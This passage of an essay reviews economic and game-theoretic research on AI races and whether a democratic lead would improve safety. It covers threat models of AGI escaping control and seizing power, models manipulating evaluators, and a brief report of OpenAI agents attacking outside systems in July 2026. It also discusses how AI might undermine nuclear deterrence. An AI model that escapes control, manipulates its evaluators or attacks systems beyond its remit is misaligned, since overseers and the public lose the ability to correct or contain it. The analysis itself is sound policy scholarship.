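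The nearest rival may be in the same country. Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, but their rule is easy to extend to pairs with different enmities. Suppose full precautions take two years. A Chinese lab seven months behind, with an enmity of 0.9, would limit the leader's safety to 0.32, while an American competitor two months behind, with an enmity of 0.1, would limit it to 0.83. A longer lead over China would therefore help. If the enmity between the American companies were 0.5, the domestic limit would fall to 0.17, and a longer lead over China would make no difference.

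Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. Merging firms therefore improves outcomes in some cases.

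Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities, or even their own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both. Teams that don't know any capabilities have little reason to think that cutting corners on safety would win them the race, whereas a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions. But when enmity is low and cutting corners strongly affects who wins, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

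In reality, the team with the best score might still lose. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states whose chances of winning depend on the gap between their scores and on how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.25 ahead after subtracting precautions wins 56 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 92 percent of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the level given by the D/e rule.

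Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. It also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but drastically cut their precautions when they learn they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. If an intelligence explosion makes a lead of a few months decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks it could, publishing evidence that the lead is short might increase the danger.

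Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they fear a disaster, and assume that democracies fear it more, by analogy with the greater care democracies take to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy still takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting. If the losing state's tests can also cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions, because neither gets the full benefit of its own care. A lead therefore improves safety less if the follower continues to build dangerous systems.

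### A follower that gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a clear lead can be more dangerous than a tie. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can use the technology without risk. Until then, each use might win the contest, fail harmlessly, or cause a disaster that hurts both sides.

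A follower that expects to lose has little reason to wait, so if its technology is good enough to win, it may use that technology before learning how to make it safe. Catching up makes the follower more careful because it can then achieve the same performance at less risk. Whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the follower's technology. A gap is more dangerous when this product is high. When it is moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up, which makes a tie more dangerous. When it is very low, neither side uses the technology until it is safe.

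This result holds only if a state can win from behind and the leader's progress does not reduce the follower's chance of success on any given attempt. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that the contest would be quite different if the follower gave up once it was far enough behind. The United States and China look more like the dangerous case than the safe one, because there is considerable hostility between them and Chinese models are effective. On this account, a moderate lead could be worse than either no lead or one so large that the follower has no hope of winning.

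They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example, enmity is 0.3, and each use of a state's most powerful technology carries some chance of disaster. If that chance is above about 20 percent, neither state uses its most powerful technology until it reaches the top level of knowledge. Below about 17 percent, both use it at every stage. Reducing the chance of disaster per use from 21 to 16 percent can therefore raise the total risk, because both states start using the technology sooner. To avoid this, a country that spent its lead on safety research would have to make the technology much safer or keep everyone from deploying it too early.

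Fear of coming second can also outweigh fear of a catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner gains a sizeable advantage and a catastrophe hurts everyone. The players race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. It would hurt a player whether it moved first or second, so making the catastrophe worse does little to make second place more attractive.

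But followers sometimes prefer to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay releasing AI to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves. Such a follower benefits from the leader's mistakes and would not gamble just because it was behind. In the model, firms release too early when moving first brings a large advantage, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar.

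*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models another option, in which the follower agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, this works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In this model, then, a larger lead can make the deal fail, whereas supporters of the entente strategy expect it to give democracies more bargaining power.

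### Buying a lead with compute

A government can affect the lead by changing what developers pay for compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The model also includes a safety tax, the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. The tax is high if a system becomes much harder to make safe as its performance improves.

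Making compute cheap enough for one developer brings the chance of avoiding disaster arbitrarily close to certainty. Its competitors can no longer keep up, so it can win easily and use its remaining compute for safety. But a small subsidy can reduce safety if the safety tax is substantial, because the subsidised developer puts much of the extra compute into performance, and a competitor that can still win has reason to put less into safety.

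The result for very large subsidies assumes that the prize is fixed. Jensen and colleagues say that it would not strictly hold if developers also valued having advanced AI sooner for its own sake. Companies that earn more from better models clearly value having them sooner. A company with an unbeatable lead might then use much of its cheap compute to make its models more capable.

Supporters of a democratic lead might hope to improve safety by helping the more careful side, which works in some race models and backfires in others. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is easy while the other thinks it is very hard, helping the one that thinks it is hard improves safety. If their views differ only somewhat, helping the more careful developer often makes things worse. The same can happen when the developers agree about how hard safety is but one would lose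 more in a disaster. Subsidising the more cautious developer leads its rival to cut corners, and the cautious developer's extra care may not make up for this. Under many assumptions it is safer to subsidise the less cautious developer, which is under more pressure to compete.

Export controls raise a rival's costs, and the model gives some support for raising costs. In one case, two identical developers both pay more for compute, and safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. Higher prices then improve safety if each 1 percent gain in performance reduces the odds of avoiding disaster by more than 1 percent. If the reduction is smaller, higher prices make safety worse, because the developers also cut back on safety work. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical cases and did not prove that they hold in general.

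### Getting ahead by skipping safety

Evolutionary models by The Anh Han and colleagues start with nobody in the lead and assume that successful strategies spread because people copy them. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a number of steps to win. Safe developers pay an extra cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip this cost and move faster, but risk a setback that affects only themselves. Developers can get ahead in this kind of race only by skipping precautions, so a lead is a sign that the leader has been careless.

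*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar game on 338 people playing in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending in each round.

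Players tended to choose the unsafe option less often when they were ahead and more often when they fell behind. This pattern came from an exploratory analysis, after the researchers' planned tests had found no effect. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also applied to pairs who had both just played safe. Players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another when they were ahead. The opponent's last move was a much more reliable predictor than who was ahead, since people played unsafe after their opponents did.

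Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, starting either safe or unsafe. When people reliably copy successful strategies, the always-unsafe strategy does best if the maximum risk is 10 percent. Starting unsafe and then copying does best at 60 percent, and starting safe and then copying does best at 90 percent. In this model, a leader can hope its restraint will spread only if the follower is copying it and the penalty for recklessness is high.

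### Whether a leader would slow down

In three models from 2026, developers can profit from capability itself, which makes a lead less reassuring. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they decide to stop for good. Each advance of the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm continues as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the rate of disaster.

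Even a monopolist, whose lead is as large as possible, develops the technology past the point where it becomes dangerous, because that is profitable. Competition can push development further, by an amount that depends on the market. In one example, AI lowers the cost of making an ordinary product. A monopolist stops at a capability of 0.51, and two competitors that can see each other's decisions stop by 0.59. In another example, each firm's income depends on its share of a market that goes mostly to the better product. With one set of numbers, a monopolist stops at about 1.9 and competitors continue to about 3.5. An unbeatable lead would therefore remove little of the danger in the first market and much of it in the second.

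*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, models firms that can speed up, slow down and resume. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the best AI is ahead of it. The leader can stay level with safety research while the follower catches up, or it can race on. The first option is close to what Amodei proposes when he says democracies can spend their lead.

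In one example, the leader is level with safety research and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, waiting is worth 0.370 to the leader and racing is worth 0.345. If the rival will race regardless, waiting is worth only 0.340, because the leader gives up its advantage for a brief period of safety. The lead makes a pause possible, but pausing is better than racing only if the leader expects its rival to slow down too.

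A longer lead can make the leader less willing to pause, because it has more profit to lose by letting its rival catch up. With the same numbers, waiting for a cooperative rival is better than racing forever only if the lead is shorter than about 0.29. Under the D/e rule, by contrast, a longer lead always allows more safety. The results differ because this leader benefits from staying ahead, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' leader benefits only from winning.

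The danger of disaster also affects the choice. In the example, if the effective disaster rate from racing is below 0.5, all-out racing is the only simple strategy that both firms will stick to. Between 0.5 and 1, they could settle into either racing or restraint. Above 1, a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Hidden models make restraint harder at intermediate levels of danger, because a firm can build a secret lead before its rival notices and reacts.

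In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three identical labs during the period between AI that automates software work on machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs in the model race for a lead, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that best serves the labs' joint interests, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, reduces the chance only to 53.6 percent.

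Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as illustrative inputs, so the exact results are not forecasts. His comparison between policies is more informative. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow only partway. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In this model, the hope of a lead causes most of the excess speed, and removing that hope is safer than giving one lab a small advantage. Gan notes that real disclosures are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals would read them too.

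### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a disaster as an accident that hurts everyone. They count the race as a success if the winner builds a safe system, even if the winner then uses it to seize power at home or attack another country. The models are therefore mainly about loss of control. They include the goal of preventing a dictatorship only through enmity, which is higher when a state has a greater fear of its rival's victory. Higher enmity leads the state to take fewer precautions.

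Few of these models let a follower steal, copy or sabotage the leader's work. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying to later research. Under the D/e rule, a follower that copied the leader's model would reduce the lead to almost nothing, too little for the leader to keep its precautions. Writers in Lawfare argue that AI knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Anthropic says distillation has helped Chinese labs stay only months behind with far less compute. Jensen and colleagues' model cannot produce that result because performance in it depends only on a developer's own compute.

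Most of the models also take the lead as given. Armstrong and colleagues assign capability at random, so a team gets its advantage without spending anything or increasing enmity. But a real country might gain a lead by restricting its rival's chips or by speeding up its own development, and either could increase enmity. If the lead is 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a national effort then lengthens the lead to 0.35 but raises enmity to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises to 56 percent. By the D/e rule, an effort to get further ahead improves safety only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

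## The argument that racing for a lead defeats its purpose

A lead could make AI safer and still not be worth pursuing, if the race for it did more harm than the lead could undo. Critics who expect this outcome argue that nobody may be able to control the AI that the winner builds, and that the race could start a war before anyone wins it. They also argue that cooperation might serve even a selfish country better, and that American racing might turn China into the rival that the United States fears. These arguments rest on different premises, so refuting one does not necessarily refute the others.

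### A race with no winner

Amodei's entente strategy calls on democracies to scale up their AI quickly. To Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, this means racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He calls the contest a "suicide race", and his reasoning runs as follows:

1. If the United States and its allies race, China will almost certainly race too.
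2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
3. Someone will probably build AGI before anyone has learned to control it.
4. An AGI that nobody controls would take power from its builder as well as from everyone else.
5. Therefore, both sides lose, whichever finishes first.

If Tegmark is right, a longer lead in AI affects only which country the disaster starts in, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

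The argument depends almost entirely on its third step. Tegmark supports this step by pointing out that experts now expect AGI sooner than they used to, and that control has turned out harder than many researchers thought it would be. Companies mostly train models not to say harmful things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, because a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner could control its AGI, so it would have reason to share the plan.

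One reader, Noosphere89, answered with a plan to train models on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before the models become capable enough to manipulate their evaluators. Tegmark replied that the plan lacked proofs and the numerical limits on risk that regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Noosphere89 thought several imperfect safeguards together could be enough. The attacks by OpenAI agents on outside systems in July 2026 are evidence that control is lagging behind capability, but they do not show that it will still lag when AGI arrives.

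The obvious reply to Tegmark is that China may race whatever the United States does. If AGI were certain to escape control, this would give the United States no reason to race, because an American AGI would not protect it against a Chinese one. But suppose the chance of escape is 60 percent, China will definitely build AGI, and the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. Holding back then guarantees a terrible outcome, while racing and winning offers a 40 percent chance of avoiding one. The reply therefore holds unless disaster is nearly certain, or extinction is much worse than domination and racing makes extinction more likely.

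Some supporters of racing also fear permanent authoritarian rule more than loss of control. Another reader of *The Hopium Wars* observed that a dictator can use AI to stay in power only if people still control it. Suppose the chance of permanent authoritarian rule is 60 percent if people keep control. If they have a 90 percent chance of keeping control, the risk of such rule is 54 percent and the risk of losing control is 10 percent. If they have only a 20 percent chance, the risk of such rule is 12 percent and the risk of losing control is 80 percent. Fear of dictatorship is therefore a good reply to someone who expects people to keep control, but Tegmark does not expect that. He adds that even people who mainly fear dictatorship have no reason to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. Both countries could keep developing AI that they can control, and nuclear weapons would still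 deter either from conquering the other. That would not help people whose own government uses such AI to repress them.

### Tool AI under national standards

Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and systems for medical research. Each country would set binding safety standards, with stricter rules for more dangerous products, and companies would have to show that their products met them. The standards would be numerical, like those for jet engines, which have a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. Companies could not release AGI until they could give a similar guarantee, and the rules would cover development as well as release.

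He thinks this requires no treaty at first. Countries regulate medicines and aircraft for their own benefit, and neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party gains by letting a domestic company build something that removes it from power. Once both countries had rules, they would have reason to harmonise them and press other countries to adopt them.

Readers objected that the definition of tool AI assumes what is in dispute. It is easy to show that people can control AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, but much harder to show this for a general assistant that writes code and runs errands. If regulators banned such assistants, their countries would give up much of AI's economic value, but to allow them, regulators would need control methods that Tegmark says nobody has.

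A government could also regulate consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. Leaders might accept some risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was domination by a rival, so self-interest would restrain them only if they considered the risk very high. Enforcement could become harder with time. One reader expected better hardware and algorithms to make AGI possible in small data centres, and then on home computers, within about ten years. Tegmark is willing to wait a couple of decades for safe AGI, and by then governments might have to monitor ordinary computers to enforce the ban.

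### When the reasons for racing are reasons to stop

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, do not claim that AI will probably escape control. They adopt the racers' own assumptions and argue that these make racing self-defeating. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. A state that did not believe both would have no strong reason to race. The argument then proceeds:

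1. If superintelligence is decisive, a rival that understands this will see the project as a threat to its survival, and may attack or sabotage it.
2. If the project survives, its builder has a system that can defeat any military on Earth. Losing control of that system would be as bad as losing a war.
3. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. Rapid progress leaves little time to develop methods of control.
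4. If the builder keeps control, the few people who command the system have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too, which endangers the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.
5. Therefore, states that accept the case for racing should prefer that nobody races.

A country racing for a lead has to survive war, loss of control over its AI and domestic tyranny in turn. If it had an 80 percent chance of surviving each, it would have only a 51 percent chance of surviving all three.

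Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which a racer might avoid provoking a war. Its rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the rival would not be racing. The racer might hide its project, but the project would need huge data centres that satellites could see. Or the rival might hold off because it still hoped to win. In that case the race would be close, and the leader would have no spare time for safety. A lead long enough to be useful for safety could also be long enough to make the rival give up hope of winning and attack.

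The case for racing often assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, regardless of what the other does. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma instead. They give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 points, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Each therefore prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.

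With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. If p is that chance, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect inspections could support an agreement. The result depends on how much better mutual restraint is than the alternatives. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back.

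The reply that a rival may race anyway is consistent with this model, because racing is the best response to a rival that is sure to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite a 10 percent chance of losing control, because it believes there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will otherwise build it and considers that outcome just as bad. If an agreement reduced the 20 percent to 5, restraint would be the safer choice. The disagreement is then over whether inspections and diplomacy could achieve that. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy, so inspectors could check it without learning many other secrets. They concede that this would change if developers could train such a system across many small sites or with much less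 compute.

### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from four premises of the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it gives a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or likely to race. They later question the second and fourth, but first they argue that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters admit even if all four are true. They set out the argument in four payoff tables, which give these scores to a single country:

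| What the scores take into account | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Greater catastrophic risk | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race if the rival races; otherwise either |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Do what the rival does |

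Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not intend the scores as measurements, so only their order matters. Counting catastrophic risk makes a mutual race score worse but does not change the order. Each country still does better by racing, so the danger alone gives neither a selfish reason to stop.

If it is doubtful that AGI would let the winner dominate, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But it still never does worse than holding back, so a country with any doubt about its rival's restraint would race. Only the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, give a country a reason to hold back. Someone who thinks those benefits are unattainable could accept the rest of the argument and still favour racing.

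They also leave open whether extinction is so much worse than defeat that a mutual race should score below holding back alone. If so, a country in the final version of the table would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Their case for greater risk is partly that alignment would not be enough. Even if each AI system does what its users want, competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to these systems, and a series of disruptions could weaken institutions until they collapse. Laws, public debate and international agreements could reduce these dangers, but they take time and require openness, and racers want secrecy.

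Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs frontier models, because researchers can learn only so much from weaker systems and the best models can help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true but deny that it is a reason to go faster. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model is becoming dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping.

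The reply therefore supports continuing to build better models, but not building them as fast as possible. It is stronger against Tegmark, because his standards would prohibit developing potentially uncontrollable AGI and so might stop researchers from studying the systems they most need to understand. In the discussion of his essay, one reader noted that a developer might want to build AGI in a sealed laboratory just to find out how dangerous it was. Warnings about the danger could make such a developer race harder, unless they also convinced the developer that the system would escape.

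### The race as an argument against safety rules

These critiques assume that racing makes countries less careful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes one way this happens. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which its supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban did not become law.

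Supporters of a lead could answer that these fears come from the lead being too short, but a longer one might not remove them. OpenAI warned in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. If a threat five years away is a reason to avoid regulation, it might remain one even with the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

Abiri argues that delaying rules makes strategic sense only if three things are true: extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause serious delay, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. He rejects all three. On delay, he argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by making approval more predictable. A British scheme that let financial companies test new products under supervision cut their authorisation time by 40 percent. Most of his evidence comes from industries such as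 finance, cars and medicines, where companies did not fear that delay would give a foreign rival a decisive advantage.

Abiri's best evidence on AI comes from China, which has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. According to him, companies there must pass security assessments before they release models to the public, so American companies are not competing with an unregulated rival. But he also reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. A similar delay in the United States could use up most of a seven-month lead if it held back development as well as release. Most leading Chinese models later passed in weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork. Delay is therefore a reasonable concern about badly designed rules but a weak argument against having rules at all.

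### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The reply that a rival will race anyway is partly a claim about China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If the United States races, it could provoke a contest that it might lose, and that might cause a war or end with nobody in control.

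Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and looser technology controls in AI than in the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many developers published their frontier models for anyone to download. Publishing models makes sense for a country that wants others to adopt its technology, but not for one that expects its best model to bring world domination. Rendall and colleagues also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who found that the story of China racing to superintelligence came almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying around it came from technology companies that stood to benefit from light regulation.

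Other evidence suggests that China does want to lead in AI. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. He also quotes Xi in 2025 calling AI a strategic technology and urging officials to master advanced chips. China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services before release, which Abiri takes as a sign that competition shapes Chinese rules as well. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

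Most of this shows that China wants to lead in AI, which is different from trying to build superintelligence first. A government can want better chips, more productive factories and a stronger army without expecting any one system to decide the balance of power. On the public evidence, Rendall and colleagues have the better case about Beijing's declared aims. They are less able to rule out hidden aims, and they limit their claim to how China talks and behaves in public. A Chinese company could also be trying to build superintelligence even if the government isn't racing to do so.

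Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. That argument also depends less on China's aims than it might seem. A Chinese lab a few months behind could overtake an American developer that stopped by continuing at its usual pace, though it might slow down too if it relied on copying American models. The finding that China is not racing therefore weakens the case for going faster more than it weakens the case for keeping a lead.

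It is harder to show that American racing would cause China to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum plausibly argue that China would have more to fear from losing and might conclude that mutual restraint was impossible. Abiri reports that Chinese companies responded to American chip controls by stockpiling chips, using foreign cloud services and speeding up their own innovation. This shows that China reacts to attempts to hold it back, but the companies would have needed to replace the lost supplies even to make ordinary AI products.

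### Leading without racing

A country could try to avoid these problems by keeping a lead without racing for it, which Katzke and Futerman accept is possible. They say that American policy mainly aims for a general technological advantage over China, which need not include a race to superintelligence. Their argument therefore applies to the more ambitious versions of the entente strategy, in which the lead eventually becomes large enough for adversaries to give up competing, but not to a policy of keeping American AI a year ahead in medicine, business and cyber defence.

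This reply also answers Tegmark if the lead is in AI that people can control, since he wants countries to develop such AI at full speed. But it does not defend the plan he attacked, which included scaling up quickly towards powerful AI. It fully answers Abiri, who objects to giving up safety rules for the sake of a lead, because a country that led without racing would keep its rules.

Export controls are a harder case for this argument. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, racing gives a country reason both to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its rivals. If the United States regulated its own companies strictly while restricting China's access to chips, it would only be slowing its rival. American developers would have less reason to cut corners, which addresses much of the worry about loss of control. But China would still find it hard to tell whether the United States wanted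 the lead for safety or for domination.

The United States could give China some evidence of its intentions by sharing what it learned about alignment. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so a country that found a better alignment method would have reason to share it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods could also help a rival build more useful AI, because customers and armies want systems that follow instructions. A leader's willingness to accept that disadvantage would help show whether it wanted the lead for safety.

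## Strategic analysis of whether a lead could become decisive

China's response to an American lead in AI would depend partly on whether the lead could grow large enough for the United States to defeat China outright. Because China has nuclear weapons, the United States would need both a stronger army and a way to stop China from destroying American cities in retaliation. Much of the debate is about whether AI could take away this ability to retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability.

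In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would bring "complete dominance", even over nuclear powers. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a more extreme comparison, which likens the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

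Unlike Iraq and the Aztecs, North Korea has nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon prefers it as an example in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and overwhelming American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. Fearon argues that AI would change this only if it let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or block nearly all of them on their way to their targets, and he doesn't expect it to do either.

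Fearon looks for tasks that would be hard for any intelligence, such as predicting which line of attack a general will choose by flipping a coin. He refuses to assume that AI could do anything the laws of physics permit. On that assumption, no defence would work, and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI projects everywhere.

### Cyber operations

Hacking is the quickest proposed route to dominance because it needs little new hardware. Aschenbrenner suggests that the owner of the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone, before deploying the systems widely.

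The main obstacle to a cyberattack on nuclear forces is that a country can disconnect them from outside networks. The forces still need some communications, but Fearon expects that strong encryption, combined with printed tables of random codes, could protect these. Even a successful attack on communications would be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government during the interruption, which brings back the difficulties of a physical attack. The effects of malware that damaged the weapons themselves could last longer, though probably not permanently.

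Encryption may be the weak point in deterrence. In an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) list new ways of breaking codes, including codes designed to withstand quantum computers, among the advances that could upset deterrence. Fearon admits he does not know how much nuclear forces depend on radio signals, which submarines and some mobile launchers need.

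Conventional forces are more exposed. Fearon thinks that if one side could remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling its rival's command networks, it could gain a large short-term battlefield advantage. If both sides had penetrated each other's systems, he expects doubt about their own weapons to make them more cautious. Rendall and colleagues warn, however, that a country in this situation might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its forces.

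### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. Situational Awareness predicts that better sensors and analysis could locate even today's quietest submarines, as well as missile launchers that move by road. It also describes a scenario in which millions of mouse-sized drones slip into a country to find and sabotage its nuclear forces.

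Superconductors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull, but they need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Superconductors that work at higher temperatures would make large networks of detectors more practical. Pruet and colleagues report that AI shows promise in the search for such materials, although nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote.

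Finding some submarines is much easier than destroying every nuclear weapon at once. Suppose an attacker must hit 200 targets and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying them all is 13 percent. If its chance against each target rises to 99.9 percent, its chance of complete success rises to 82 percent. The core of Fearon's case is that the attacker would have to know which figure was right, and no country can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's whole arsenal. AI could improve simulations of such an attack, but nobody could check them against a real attempt.

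The defender can also make the search harder. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, and that decoys can make the problem arbitrarily difficult. A country could hide weapons on the seabed, or keep its submarines in a large inland lake such as Baikal, where enemy vessels cannot follow.

These countermeasures take time to build, so a sudden breakthrough could leave a country vulnerable for a while. Fearon accepts that AI might reduce the damage an attacker could expect from retaliation, but he doubts that a leader would attack even then, since even a few surviving weapons could destroy several cities. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

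### Missile defence

A country that could intercept every incoming missile would not need to find them all beforehand. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%". Nuclear defence is more demanding, because if those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

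Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That would require an industrial boom as well as better software. While the factories were growing, the rival could build more missiles and decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably.

A country that lost confidence in its missiles could also turn to other ways of delivering nuclear weapons. It might hide small nuclear bombs in its rival's cities. Fearon points out that smugglers move huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders, and that Ukraine hid drones deep inside Russia before using them against Russian airfields. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances.

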